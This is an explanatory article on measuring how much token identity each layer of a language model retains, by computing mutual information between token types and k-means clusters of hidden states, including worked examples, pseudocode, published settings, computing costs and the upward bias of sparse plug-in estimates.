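# Estimating how much token identity a neural layer retains, using mutual information over k-means clusters

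## Token identity, hidden states and mutual information

A language model splits text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and represents each token as a vector of several hundred or several thousand numbers. A stack of layers updates these vectors in turn, and the model makes its prediction from the vectors at the top. At the bottom of the stack, a vector depends only on the token and its position. Higher up, it also contains information about the surrounding words and what the model is about to predict, so the original token may become harder to identify. One way to measure this is to sort a layer's vectors into groups of similar ones, usually with the k-means algorithm, and calculate the mutual information between group and token, which is how much knowing the group reduces uncertainty about the token.

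### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Every model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026) lists vocabulary sizes from 32,000 entries for the Llama 2 models to 201,088 for gpt-oss. A token type is one entry in the vocabulary, and an occurrence is one appearance of that entry in a text. If each word is one token, "the cat saw the dog" has five occurrences and four types. The token identity at a given position is the type that appears there.

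A hidden state is the vector that the model holds for one position after one layer. Pythia-70m, a small open model, has six layers and hidden states of 512 numbers, according to *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026). The seven larger models in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) have hidden states of 1,600 to 5,376 numbers.

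Nearly all current language models are Transformers, which build each hidden state from an embedding, a vector learned for each token type. In the models that Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) trained and analysed for *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, the starting vector is the sum of a token embedding and a position embedding, so it contains no information about the rest of the sentence. Context enters through attention. Each layer compares the vector at one position with the vectors at others, uses the comparisons to weight the others' content, and adds the weighted mixture to the vector at that position. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. McCormick (2025) compares this process to an assembly line, with each module making its own adjustment to the vector as it passes through.

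The token "bank" starts from the same embedding after "river" as after "savings", but the two representations become different as attention adds information from their contexts. The available context depends on the kind of model. A left-to-right language model (LM) learns to predict the next token using only the tokens before it. A masked language model (MLM) learns to restore tokens that were hidden or replaced during training, and can use context from both sides.

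*DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes a Transformer that carries several parallel vectors per position between layers and mixes them into a single vector of ordinary length to form each layer's input. Anyone measuring such a model has to specify which of these vectors they treat as the hidden state.

### Entropy and mutual information

Suppose someone picks a position in a text at random and an observer has to guess the token type there. The observer's average uncertainty is the entropy of the token distribution,

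H(T) = −Σₜ p(t) log₂ p(t),

where p(t) is the share of occurrences that belong to type t. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, the uncertainty of one fair coin toss. Natural logarithms give nats instead, and 1 nat is 1.44 bits. Entropy is highest when all types are equally frequent, and then equals the logarithm of their number: 9.97 bits for 1,000 types, 14.97 bits for 32,000. Real text is lopsided, with a few types supplying much of it, so its entropy lies below these figures.

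Now the observer learns that the hidden state at this position fell into cluster c. Some uncertainty remains, and its average over all clusters is the conditional entropy,

H(T|C) = −Σ_c p(c) Σₜ p(t|c) log₂ p(t|c).

Mutual information is the difference between the uncertainty before and after:

I(T;C) = H(T) − H(T|C).

If four types, "is", "are", "was" and "were", are equally frequent, H(T) is 2 bits. If each type has its own cluster, the cluster number identifies the type, so H(T|C) is zero and the mutual information is the full 2 bits. If "is" and "are" share one cluster and "was" and "were" share another, the cluster identifies the tense but leaves two equally likely types, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If all four types are spread evenly over every cluster, the mutual information is zero.

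Mutual information can be well below its maximum even when accuracy is high. If two types are equally frequent and each of two clusters is made up nine-tenths of a different type, an observer who knows the cluster can guess the type correctly 90% of the time. The remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits out of a possible 1.

I(T;C) cannot exceed H(T), because knowing the cluster cannot remove more uncertainty about the token than there was. It is also symmetric, I(T;C) = H(C) − H(C|T), so it cannot exceed H(C), the entropy of the cluster numbers, which is at most log₂ K for K clusters.

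A further limit comes from the data-processing inequality, which is central to the analysis of neural networks in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017). If one variable influences a second, and the second alone determines a third, then the third cannot contain more information about the first than the second does. The cluster number depends only on the hidden state, so clustering can lose information about the token but cannot create any, provided the probabilities are the true ones and not frequencies from a limited sample.

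### The information bottleneck

The habit of measuring mutual information layer by layer comes from a theory about what good internal representations should contain. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, started from the observation that a signal usually contains far more than anyone needs from it. A recording of speech has an entropy orders of magnitude higher than the transcript of the same words. If only the words matter, most of the recording is dispensable, and what makes it dispensable is the choice of a second variable, here the transcript. They therefore looked for a summary S of a signal X that is as short as possible while still informative about a target Y, and wrote the trade-off as the minimisation of

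I(S;X) − β I(S;Y).

The first term penalizes retaining detail about the signal, and the second rewards predicting the target. The number β sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. When β is zero, the best summary puts everything into a single group, and as β grows, the summary becomes more detailed.

Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, proposed to read a deep network this way. Each layer is a summary of the input, computed from the layer below, and a good layer keeps what helps to predict the output and drops the rest. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby followed with experiments in which, after a short phase of fitting the training labels, networks spent most of their training reducing the layers' information about the input. They believed this compression to be largely responsible for the absence of overfitting. (In their papers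 the letter T stands for a layer. Here it stands for the token.)

The theory is not established as a general account of neural networks. Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, reviewed some twenty experimental papers and judged the evidence for a causal link between compression and good generalisation less convincing than the evidence against one. Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, trained 375 networks whose neurons output only 0 or 1, which removes some measurement difficulties. Compression late in training was common, but its relation to accuracy had no consistent sign. The rank correlation between retained information and accuracy was −0.76 in one group of networks, as the theory would suggest, and +0.86 in another, where the more compressed networks tended to be less accurate.

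The information bottleneck theory motivated Voita and colleagues' measurements, but the measurements do not depend on the theory being true. They also had to adapt the theory, because they studied the hidden state at one position rather than a whole layer. That state is used for the prediction at its own position, and it also supplies information to other positions through attention. Which information can be discarded then depends on the training objective. An LM is trained to predict the next token, so parts of the current token's identity may no longer be useful, whereas an MLM has to output the token that belongs at the position.

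Each layer is a function of the one below, so by the data-processing inequality, information about a token that is lost from a whole layer cannot be recovered in later layers. The hidden state at a single position can regain information about its token, however, because it also takes in content from other positions, which may hold clues to that token.

### From a grid to clusters

All of these quantities come from counting, which only works if values recur. Hidden states are vectors of real numbers, and once they include context, two occurrences almost never produce exactly the same vector. If raw vectors were counted, each would appear only once and so identify a single token. H(T|C) would then be zero and the estimate would equal H(T), at any layer of any model. The vectors therefore have to be grouped into a limited number of cells first, with all vectors in a cell treated as the same.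 Tishby and colleagues noted in 1999 that a continuous space "should first be quantized".

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby did this by binning. Their networks were tiny, with hidden layers of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 neurons. Each input was a string of 12 binary digits, so there were 4,096 possible inputs, all equally likely. Each neuron's output lay between −1 and 1. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided that range into 30 equal intervals and described a layer's state by listing the interval each neuron's output fell into. Two inputs had the same state if their lists were identical.

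The trouble is the number of possible lists. As Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, set out, m intervals in each of d directions make mᵈ cells:

| Neurons in the layer | Cells with 30 intervals per neuron |
|---|---|
| 2 | 900 |
| 4 | 810,000 |
| 12 | about 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| 512 | about 10⁷⁵⁶ |

Only the two-neuron layer has fewer cells than inputs. In the 12-neuron layer, the cells outnumber the inputs by more than a hundred trillion to one, and the estimate can drop below its ceiling only where different inputs produce nearly identical outputs. At 512 neurons, the width that Voita and colleagues worked with, no sample of text comes close to filling the grid. A coarser grid would not help, since even two intervals per neuron give 2⁵¹² cells, about 10¹⁵⁴.

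A grid with too many cells fails in the same way as no grid. Almost every vector sits alone in its cell, so each occurrence again appears to have a unique state. Nothnagel and Geiger drew 1,000 random strings of binary digits with a known entropy and computed the plug-in estimate, which treats observed frequencies as the true probabilities. The estimate already began to fall short of the true entropy at seven or eight digits. With longer strings it levelled off near log₂ 1,000, or just under 10 bits, a limit set by the sample size however large the true entropy was. For token identity the corresponding plateau is H(T), and a layer profile, the curve of the estimate from the lowest layer to the highest, would be flat.

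How finely to divide the grid is also an arbitrary choice. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, repeated the binning with 30, 100 and 256 intervals per neuron, and the estimates rose with the number of intervals in every layer. Researchers disagree about what such estimates measure.

Clustering avoids the explosion because the number of cells no longer depends on how many dimensions the vectors have. K-means starts from K provisional centres, assigns each vector to the nearest centre, and moves each centre to the mean of the vectors assigned to it. It repeats the last two steps until the clusters barely change. The cells end up where the vectors are, whereas a grid would also divide up the vast empty regions. A faster variant, mini-batch k-means, updates the centres from small random portions of the data.

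The precedent that Voita and colleagues cite comes from image generation and doesn't involve tokens or mutual information. *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues, 2018) compares the output of image generators with real images. It distinguishes poor samples, which lower precision, from missing variety, which lowers recall. Sajjadi and colleagues passed real and generated images through a network already trained on image recognition, took the vectors from one of its layers, and clustered the two sets together using mini-batch k-means with 20 clusters. They then compared how the real and generated images were distributed over the clusters. A cluster with many real images and hardly any generated ones counts against recall, and the reverse counts against precision. Since k-means starts from random centres, they ran the procedure several times and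 averaged the resulting precision-recall curves.

They tested it on image collections with ten classes, using five as the reference. Leaving out some of those five reduced recall, and adding other classes reduced precision, as it should. They also stressed that the method works on any kind of data with a meaningful embedding, and applied it to generated text.

Later work on image generators found problems with the clustering step or replaced it. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (2019) repeated the test on artificial two-dimensional data and found the method broadly correct, apart from artifacts that k-means introduced. *Revisiting Precision and Recall Definition for Generative Model Evaluation* (2019) replaced the clusters with a classifier trained to distinguish the two sets of samples.

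Voita and colleagues kept the clustering but labeled each vector with its token type instead of "real" or "generated". They also replaced precision and recall with the mutual information between token type and cluster number. They measured this at every layer of models trained for different tasks, and the curves of mutual information across layers differed with the task.

They also needed many more than 20 clusters. With 20, knowing a vector's cluster gives at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, of information, while the identity of a token among the 1,000 frequent types they studied can have an entropy of almost 10 bits. They used 10,000 clusters for about 5 million occurrences, an average of about 500 vectors per cluster.

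## How to compute the estimate, step by step

The measurement takes a trained model and a sample of text, and gives one value of I(T;C) per layer.

### The procedure

The first step is to choose which token types to include. Voita and colleagues trained models with a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens and kept the 1,000 most frequent. A short list of frequent types keeps the table of counts manageable and gives each type many occurrences. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, applied the method to a recurrent text classifier and tried two lists of 1,000 words. One contained the most frequent words. The other was a random sample, with each word's chance of selection proportional to its frequency raised to the power ¾, which includes more of the rarer words.

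Next, the analyst runs the model on the text. The input must be whole sentences, even if only one token in each is on the list, because attention draws on the other positions. Text that the model did not see in training is preferable, and Voita and colleagues set aside 2.8 million sentence pairs from one of their datasets for analysis. At every position whose token is on the list, the analyst saves the token and the hidden state after each layer. The starting vector is also worth saving, as layer 0, because it contains the token embedding before any context is added.

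Each layer then gets its own k-means clustering, because layers represent tokens differently and centres fitted at one layer can't be used at another. Cluster 17 at layer 2 has no connection with cluster 17 at layer 3. Each saved state gets the number of its nearest centre. The mutual information is computed only from a table of how often each token lands in each cluster.

```
choose a list V of token types

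for each sentence in the sample:
    run the whole sentence through the model
    for each position whose token is in V:
        save the token and its state at every layer

for each layer:
    fit k-means with K clusters to the states
    set every count n[t, c] to 0
    for each occurrence to be counted, with token t:
        c = number of the centre nearest to its state
        n[t, c] = n[t, c] + 1

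    N      = sum of all counts
    p(t,c) = n[t, c] / N
    p(t)   = sum of p(t,c) over clusters
    p(c)   = sum of p(t,c) over tokens

    I = sum of p(t,c) * log2( p(t,c) / (p(t) * p(c)) )
        over all cells with n[t, c] > 0
    H = - sum of p(t) * log2( p(t) )
    report I and I / H
```

Empty cells add nothing to the sum, so the program skips them. With 1,000 types and 10,000 clusters, the table has 10 million cells, and 5 million occurrences leave at least half of them empty.

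### A table worked by hand

Suppose two tokens, A and B, occur four times each, and k-means has made two clusters.

| | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Token B | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Each token accounts for half of the occurrences, so H(T) is 1 bit. In cluster 1, three quarters of the occurrences are A and one quarter are B, which leaves an uncertainty of

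−(¾ log₂ ¾ + ¼ log₂ ¼) = 0.81 bits.

Cluster 2 has the reverse token proportions, so its entropy is also 0.81 bits. H(T|C) is therefore 0.81 bits, and I(T;C) = 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 bits out of a possible 1.

The formula in the pseudocode gives the same figure when summed over the cells. If token and cluster were unrelated, each cell would hold a quarter of all occurrences. Each of the two cells with a count of 3 holds three eighths, 1.5 times the expected share, and contributes ⅜ × log₂ 1.5 = 0.219. Each of the two cells with a count of 1 holds one eighth, half the expected share, and contributes ⅛ × log₂ 0.5 = −0.125. The sum is 0.439 − 0.250 = 0.189. The total is never negative, even though individual cells can contribute negative amounts.

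### Dividing by H(T)

A value in bits is hard to compare across studies, since a list of 39 speech sounds has a much lower entropy than a list of 1,000 tokens. Dividing by H(T) puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1:

I(T;C) / H(T) = 1 − H(T|C) / H(T).

Knowing the cluster number removes this fraction of the uncertainty about the token. In the worked example the fraction is 0.19, the same as the mutual information in bits, because H(T) is 1 bit.

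Speech researchers call this ratio phone-normalised mutual information, where a phone is a single speech sound. The name comes from *HuBERT* (Hsu, Bolte and colleagues, 2021), which trained a speech model to predict the k-means cluster numbers of stretches of audio hidden from it. To measure how closely the clusters matched real speech sounds, Hsu and colleagues used an automatic system to align the recordings with their transcripts and give every 20-millisecond frame a phone label. They then counted how often each phone occurred with each cluster, computed the mutual information as above, and divided it by the entropy of the phones.

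H(T) has to be computed from the same occurrences that are counted in the table. Dividing by the entropy of the full text would be wrong, because that entropy also covers all the types that are not on the list.

Other divisors are also used under the name "normalised mutual information" and can give quite different values, so a normalised value should be reported with its divisor. Suppose there are 1,000 equally frequent types, each split evenly across ten clusters that contain no other type. The cluster number then identifies the token without error. Mutual information is 9.97 bits, which is all of H(T), while H(C) is 13.29 bits. Dividing by H(T) gives a score of 1, but dividing by the mean of the two entropies gives 0.86, which wrongly suggests that some of the token's identity is missing.

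The units of the estimate depend on the base of the logarithm. *Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-Supervised Speech Representation Model* (Pasad, Chou and Livescu, 2021) gives maximum values of 3.6 for its 39 phones and 6.2 for its 500 words. These are apparently in nats, since the natural logarithms of 39 and 500 are 3.66 and 6.21. In bits, the maxima would be about 5.3 and 9.0.

### Two ceilings, and why a sample can break through the true value

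Write h for the hidden state. The quantity of real interest is I(T;h), the information about the token in the state itself, and I(T;C) stands in for it. By the data-processing inequality, the stand-in can never be too large, provided the probabilities are the true ones. The proof for this case splits up the information that h and C together provide about the token in two different orders:

I(T; h,C) = I(T;h) + I(T;C|h)

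I(T; h,C) = I(T;C) + I(T;h|C).

The vertical bar means "given". Once the centres are fixed, the state determines the cluster number, so someone who already knows h learns nothing from C, and I(T;C|h) is zero. Setting the two lines equal gives

I(T;h) = I(T;C) + I(T;h|C).

The last term cannot be negative, so I(T;C) ≤ I(T;h). That term is also exactly what clustering throws away, namely whatever in the states would have told apart the tokens that share a cluster. Since I(T;h), like any mutual information with the token, cannot exceed H(T),

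I(T;C) ≤ I(T;h) ≤ H(T).

The proof's only requirement for the clustering is that the state determines the cluster number, so the proof still holds if k-means stopped early or got stuck in a poor arrangement.

The second ceiling is log K, because C takes at most K values. *Discrete Infomax Codes for Supervised Representation Learning* (2019) uses the same limit for a network trained to turn its inputs into discrete codes. Even when log K is above H(T), the estimate reaches H(T) only if every cluster contains a single type, which requires at least as many clusters as types.

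All this concerns true probabilities, but the program has only observed frequencies, and the plug-in estimate it computes from them can exceed the true I(T;C), and even the true I(T;h). Suppose that token and cluster in the small table above were independent, so that the true value was zero, and that each cluster still received four of the eight occurrences. Of the 70 ways to pick the four that go into cluster 1, 34 give an estimate of at least 0.19 bits, so chance alone would match or exceed the result worked out by hand almost half the time. Some researchers use a version of the measure corrected for chance agreement, as *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) does for clusters and emotion labels.

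### Settings in published work

Studies differ widely in the number of occurrences and clusters they use, and in the kind of label. *How does Architecture Influence the Base Capabilities of Pre-trained Language Models?* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses the estimate to find out which parts of a Transformer contribute most to its predictions. Pasad and colleagues studied the speech model wav2vec 2.0. Because speech models produce many vectors per word, the team averaged all the vectors within each word. For each phone, they averaged only the vectors in its middle third, where neighbouring sounds interfere least.

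| Study | Labels | Occurrences | Clusters, K | log₂ K (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voita and colleagues | 1,000 most frequent tokens | 5 million | 10,000 | 13.3 |
| Tutek and Šnajder | 1,000 words | up to 1 million | 1,000 | 10.0 |
| Lu and colleagues | output tokens, vocabulary of 30,522 | 6.94 million | 2,000 | 11.0 |
| Pasad and colleagues, phones | 39 phones | 187,000 to fit, 7,600 to count | 500 | 9.0 |
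| Pasad and colleagues, words | 500 words | 427,000 to fit, 6,900 to count | 5,000 | 12.3 |

Voita and colleagues and Pasad and colleagues use about ten or more clusters per type. Tutek and Šnajder use one cluster per type, so their estimate could reach its maximum only if each type's states formed a single cluster that contained no other type. Lu and colleagues did not restrict the list of types. If more than 2,000 types occur in their sample, which is very likely with 6.94 million tokens, some of their 2,000 clusters must contain several types, and the estimate must stay below H(T) at every layer.

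Pasad's later thesis, *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (2025), tried six cluster counts from 39 to 1,000 for phones and six from 500 to 5,000 for words, whereas the 2021 study had used a single value. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) used only 50 to 200 clusters and required each to contain at least two vectors.

Voita and colleagues write that they made N=10000 clusters "using mini-batch k-means with k=100". The letter k usually means the number of clusters, but here N is that number, and the 100 appears to be the batch size, the number of vectors the algorithm uses for each update of the cluster centres. Tutek and Šnajder read it that way and report a batch size of 100 for their own runs. A batch of 100 can move at most 100 of the 10,000 centres. Later studies used larger batches: 1,024 vectors for Lu and colleagues,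 1,500 for phones and 4,000 for words in Pasad's thesis, and 10,000 for Hsu and colleagues.

### Choices left to the analyst

The label can be either the input token at a position or the output token the model should produce there. For a left-to-right model, these are the current token and the next one. Voita and colleagues measured both and compared them using only occurrences where both tokens were among the 1,000 most frequent.

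In a masked model, the input and output tokens are identical on unaltered text, so the two measurements coincide. At a masked position, the input is always the same mask symbol, which has no entropy, so the state can contain no information about it. Voita and colleagues therefore used the positions where training replaces the token with a random one, because the input and output tokens both vary there and usually differ. These positions make up only 1.5% of the text, since training selects 15% of tokens for prediction and replaces a tenth of those at random. Lu and colleagues were interested only in the output token, so they could use the masked positions.

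Tutek and Šnajder took a third approach, clustering the word embeddings as well as the hidden states and comparing the two sets of cluster numbers. An embedding's cluster number is equivalent to the token label only if every word's embedding has its own cluster. If two words share an embedding cluster, the measurement can't show whether the hidden states distinguish them.

The clusters can be fitted on the same data used for counting or on separate data. Voita and colleagues appear to have used the same 5 million token occurrences for both. Pasad and colleagues fitted the cluster centres on one part of a speech collection and counted on another, assigning each new segment to its nearest centre. Hsu and colleagues did the same.

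K-means doesn't use the token labels, so fitting and counting on the same data is less risky than it would be for a trained classifier, but the centres still adapt to the particular vectors in the sample. With one cluster per vector, the estimate would again be H(T) at every layer. Fitting on separate data removes this effect, because the centres are fixed before the counting starts, but it doesn't fix a shortage of counts. Pasad and colleagues counted 6,900 word segments over 5,000 clusters, or 1.4 per cluster on average, and a cluster with a single segment always seems to identify its word perfectly. Anyone who splits the data should therefore keep a large part of it for counting.

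Another option is to balance the number of examples per label before fitting the clusters. Pasad and colleagues fitted their cluster centres to roughly equal numbers of examples of each phone or word, so that common ones would not take up most of the clusters. They found similar trends without balancing.

**Starting centres and repeated runs.** K-means can produce different clusterings from different starting centres. The usual remedy is k-means++, which picks starting centres one at a time and favours vectors far from those already chosen. Lu and colleagues used it, and Hsu and colleagues combined it with 20 random starts. With several runs, the one to keep is the one with the smallest total squared distance between the vectors and their centres. Choosing the run with the highest mutual information would bias the estimate upwards.

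Repeating the estimate also shows how much it depends on chance. Hsu and colleagues ran k-means ten times for each of several settings, with 100 or 500 clusters fitted to between 1 and 100 hours of speech. The standard deviation of the normalised score never exceeded 0.012. Pasad and colleagues instead repeated each experiment on four different data samples, and their estimates typically differed by less than 0.07, apparently in nats. A careful study would report both the variation between k-means runs and the variation between data samples. *TokenFormer* (2026), which measures what a recommendation model's vectors retain about users' actions, computes the k-means estimate at several cluster counts for each random seed and reports the mean over seeds.

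The mutual information estimate can be stable across runs even when the clusters are not, because two runs may divide one token's states differently and still separate them equally well from those of other tokens. *Clozing the Gap* (2026), a study of reading times, tested the stability of clusters of GPT-2's token embeddings. It compared pairs of clusterings using the adjusted Rand index, which measures how consistently two clusterings group the same items together. Interpreting individual clusters requires this kind of check, but the spread of the estimate across runs is enough if only the mutual information is needed.

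**Scaling the vectors.** Pasad's thesis subtracts the mean from each dimension before applying any of its measures. This doesn't affect k-means clusters, because it shifts all vectors equally and leaves the distances between them unchanged. Multiplying every vector in a layer by the same number doesn't change the clusters either, so a layer with longer vectors needs no correction for their length. Rescaling the dimensions separately changes which vectors are close together, so it can change the estimate even though the states lose no information. Scaling each vector to length 1 also changes the clusters, because k-means then compares only directions. The analyst should treat the vectors the same way at every layer.

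### Computing cost

Nearly all the computation goes into comparing vectors with centres. For N vectors of d numbers each and K centres, one full pass takes a number of operations proportional to N × K × d (*Flash-KMeans*, Yang, Xi and colleagues, 2026). With the settings of Voita and colleagues, that is 5 million × 10,000 × 512, or about 26 trillion multiplications. They had three models of six layers each, so the study needed at least 18 clusterings. Mini-batches greatly reduce the computation needed for fitting, but the final assignment still compares every vector with every centre once.

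Storage grows with the model's width. At four bytes per number, 5 million states of 512 numbers take up about 10 gigabytes per layer, while states of 5,376 numbers would take up about 108 gigabytes. Lu and colleagues found the estimate demanding to compute at high dimensions and applied it only to their small models, whose states had 128 numbers. To include models whose states had 768 numbers, they switched to a simpler test. They averaged the states belonging to each output token and checked how often a state was closest in direction to the average for its own token.

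K-means can be slow on large datasets. In *mHuBERT-147*, Zanon Boito, Iyer and colleagues (2024) trained a HuBERT-style speech model on 147 languages. They fitted 1,000 clusters to an 850-gigabyte sample of vectors with 768 numbers each. The k-means implementation in scikit-learn, a standard Python library, had not finished after four days. They switched to faiss, a library for searching and clustering large collections of vectors, which finished in 40 hours and then assigned cluster numbers 5.2 times faster. The states of the full training set took up 48 terabytes in each round of training.

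Zanon Boito and colleagues needed so much data because they used the cluster numbers as training targets. An ordinary measurement uses about five million states, which take up about 15 gigabytes at the same width, less than a fiftieth of the size of their data. Their faiss configuration also reduces computation by compressing each vector to 64 numbers before clustering. The bound I(T;C) ≤ I(T;h) still holds because the state still determines the cluster number, but the compression may discard some token identity that full k-means would have kept. They checked that models trained with either clustering method recognised speech about equally well, but this doesn't test how compression affects the mutual information.

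Newer software makes such shortcuts less necessary. A standard program for graphics processors stores the distance from every vector to every centre, then reads the whole list back to find the smallest distance for each vector. For 5 million vectors and 10,000 centres, the list has 50 billion entries and takes up 200 gigabytes. In one configuration that Yang and colleagues timed, calculating the distances took 2.6 milliseconds and moving them in and out of memory took about 23. Their program keeps only the nearest centre found so far for each vector instead of storing the list. It computes k-means without approximation and handled a billion vectors. It ran up to 33 times faster than Nvidia's cuML library and over 200 times faster than faiss. *A Super Fast K-means for Indexing Vector Embeddings* (2026) tested another program with 1,000 to 100,000 clusters. On a graphics processor, it was faster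 than faiss and Nvidia's cuVS library on every dataset with at least 10,000 clusters, which is the number Voita and colleagues used.

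## How the number of clusters and the sample size change the result

Increasing the number of clusters K can raise the estimate in two ways. Smaller clusters can separate tokens that a coarser clustering puts together, which brings I(T;C) closer to the information the hidden states contain about the token. They also leave fewer occurrences in each cell of the count table, and sparse counts push the plug-in estimate up even when the states contain no such information. A higher value at a larger K is therefore not in itself evidence that the clusters capture more information about the token.

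### Real gains from finer clusters

Splitting one cluster in two and leaving the others unchanged cannot lower the true I(T;C), by the data-processing inequality, because the new cluster label determines the old one. But k-means with a larger K redraws all the boundaries instead of splitting existing clusters, and some of the new clusters may group tokens that the coarser clustering separated. I(T;C) can therefore drop slightly as K grows, though it usually rises.

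Hsu and colleagues measured this for speech. They clustered two kinds of vectors and computed the phone-normalised mutual information for each. One kind was MFCCs, a standard summary of the sound spectrum in 39 numbers. The other was the output of layer 6 of their HuBERT model. With k-means fitted to 100 hours of speech, the scores were:

| Vectors | K = 100 | K = 500 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFCCs | 0.253 | 0.287 | 0.034 |
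| HuBERT, layer 6 | 0.575 | 0.686 | 0.111 |

A separate series on MFCCs gave 0.227, 0.243 and 0.276 for 50, 100 and 500 clusters. Increasing the amount of speech used to fit the clusters from 1 hour to 100 hours had a much smaller effect, adding at most 0.012.

These rises are mostly real. Hsu and colleagues scored the clusters on LibriSpeech's two development sets, which contain about ten hours of speech, or nearly two million frames of 20 milliseconds. With 50 phone labels and 500 clusters, sparse counts would add only about 0.002 to the normalised score. Neighbouring frames resemble each other, but even if only one in ten counted as an independent observation, the error would be about 0.02. HuBERT's lead over MFCCs does depend on K, though, growing from 0.32 with 100 clusters to 0.40 with 500.

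Other measures of cluster quality also change with K. For MFCCs, the average share of a cluster's frames that belong to its most common phone rose from 0.335 to 0.356 when K increased from 100 to 500. The share of a phone's frames in its most common cluster fell from 0.099 to 0.031, because each phone's frames were divided among more clusters. Hsu and colleagues warn against comparing the first measure across different values of K, since it would reach 100% if every frame had its own cluster.

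Mutual information has the same defect. When each cluster contains only one occurrence, the estimate equals H(T) regardless of what the layer retains. Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023) work through this case in *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection*. Putting every object in its own group gives no information about which objects belong together, so the correct value is zero, but the formula returns its maximum.

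### The size of the upward error

The error appears long before that limit. In *Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison*, Vinh, Epps and Bailey (2009) randomly assigned between 30 and 2,000 data points to K clusters and compared the result with a fixed "true" grouping, averaging over 10,000 random assignments for each K. Normalised mutual information rose steadily with K, so a random assignment to seven clusters would tend to score higher than a random assignment to three. The rise was clearest when there were few points per cluster.

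The cause lies in how the plug-in estimate treats entropy. Let pᵢ be the true probability of cell i and qᵢ its observed frequency among N independent occurrences. The observed entropy can be written exactly as

Ĥ = H + Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) log pᵢ − Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ).

The middle term averages to zero over repeated samples. The last sum is never negative, so the observed entropy is too low on average. Chance puts too many observations in some cells and too few in others, which makes a sample look more orderly than its source. For large samples, the last sum is close to ½ Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ)²/pᵢ, and the average of (qᵢ − pᵢ)² is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/N, so with m possible cells the average shortfall is about (m − 1)/(2N) nats.

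Mutual information equals H(T) + H(C) − H(T,C), where the last term is the entropy of the whole table. The table has far more cells than either of its margins, so its entropy suffers the largest shortfall, and subtracting a number that is too low gives a result that is too high. If M is the number of cells that occurrences can fall into, the three errors combine to

bias ≈ (M − types − clusters + 1) / 2N nats.

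Voita and colleagues use 1,000 token types, 10,000 clusters and 5 million occurrences. These settings give an upward bias of 1.0 nat, or 1.44 bits, if every combination of type and cluster can occur. The mutual information cannot exceed H(T), which is at most 9.97 bits, so up to a seventh of that ceiling could be an artefact.

In real tables, a cluster usually contains only a few related token types, so M is far smaller than 10 million. The figure of 1.44 bits applies to a layer whose clusters are unrelated to the tokens.

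The formula above for a full table also follows from the G-test, a classical test of whether a table's rows and columns are independent. Romano, Vinh and colleagues (2015), in *Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures*, note that the test's statistic, G, is 2N times the plug-in estimate in nats. If the rows and columns are independent and the counts are large enough, G averages (types − 1) × (clusters − 1), so the plug-in estimate averages that product divided by 2N.

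"Large enough" is the difficulty. At 5 million occurrences for 10 million cells, there is half an occurrence per cell, and the derivation assumed many. Paninski (2003), in *Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information*, analysed this sparse regime and derived the error for cells that are all equally likely. With c occurrences per cell, the shortfall in the table's entropy is

E[log(1 + X)] − log c nats,

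where X is a random count from a Poisson distribution with mean c. The next table applies this to 5 million occurrences of 1,000 equally frequent types, distributed over equal-sized clusters without regard to type.

| Clusters, K | Occurrences per cell | Simple formula (bits) | Paninski's formula (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 1.44 | 1.45 |
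| 100,000 | 0.05 | 14.4 | 4.37 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005 | 144 | 7.65 |
| 5,000,000 | 0.001 | 721 | 9.97 |

The true mutual information is zero in every row, but the estimate reaches H(T) in the last row. The simple formula happens to be nearly right at half an occurrence per cell because the two curves cross near there. With ten times as many clusters, the formula gives an error larger than H(T).

Paninski also proved that, for any sample size and any distribution, the table's entropy falls short of its true value by at most log(1 + (M − 1)/N) on average. For M = 10 million cells and N = 5 million occurrences, this limit is log 3, or 1.58 bits, so the mutual information is too high by at most that much on average.

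Small counting sets can inflate the estimate much more. Pasad and colleagues counted 6,900 spoken words of 500 types over 5,000 clusters. If words and clusters were unrelated and both evenly distributed, the estimate would still average about 5.4 nats, out of a maximum of 6.2. Their clusters are not random, so the actual error must be smaller, but the table alone doesn't show by how much.

Paninski found that in sparse tables the plug-in estimate varies little from sample to sample while remaining far from the true value, so repeating the measurement won't reveal the error, and the usual error bars are much too narrow. A larger sample doesn't help if K grows in proportion to it, because the error depends on the number of occurrences per cell. As long as that number stays bounded, the error doesn't vanish, even with unlimited data.

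### Why the error differs between layers

M depends on how the tokens are distributed over the clusters, which changes from layer to layer. The error therefore also varies between layers, so it can change the shape of the layer profile as well as shift it up.

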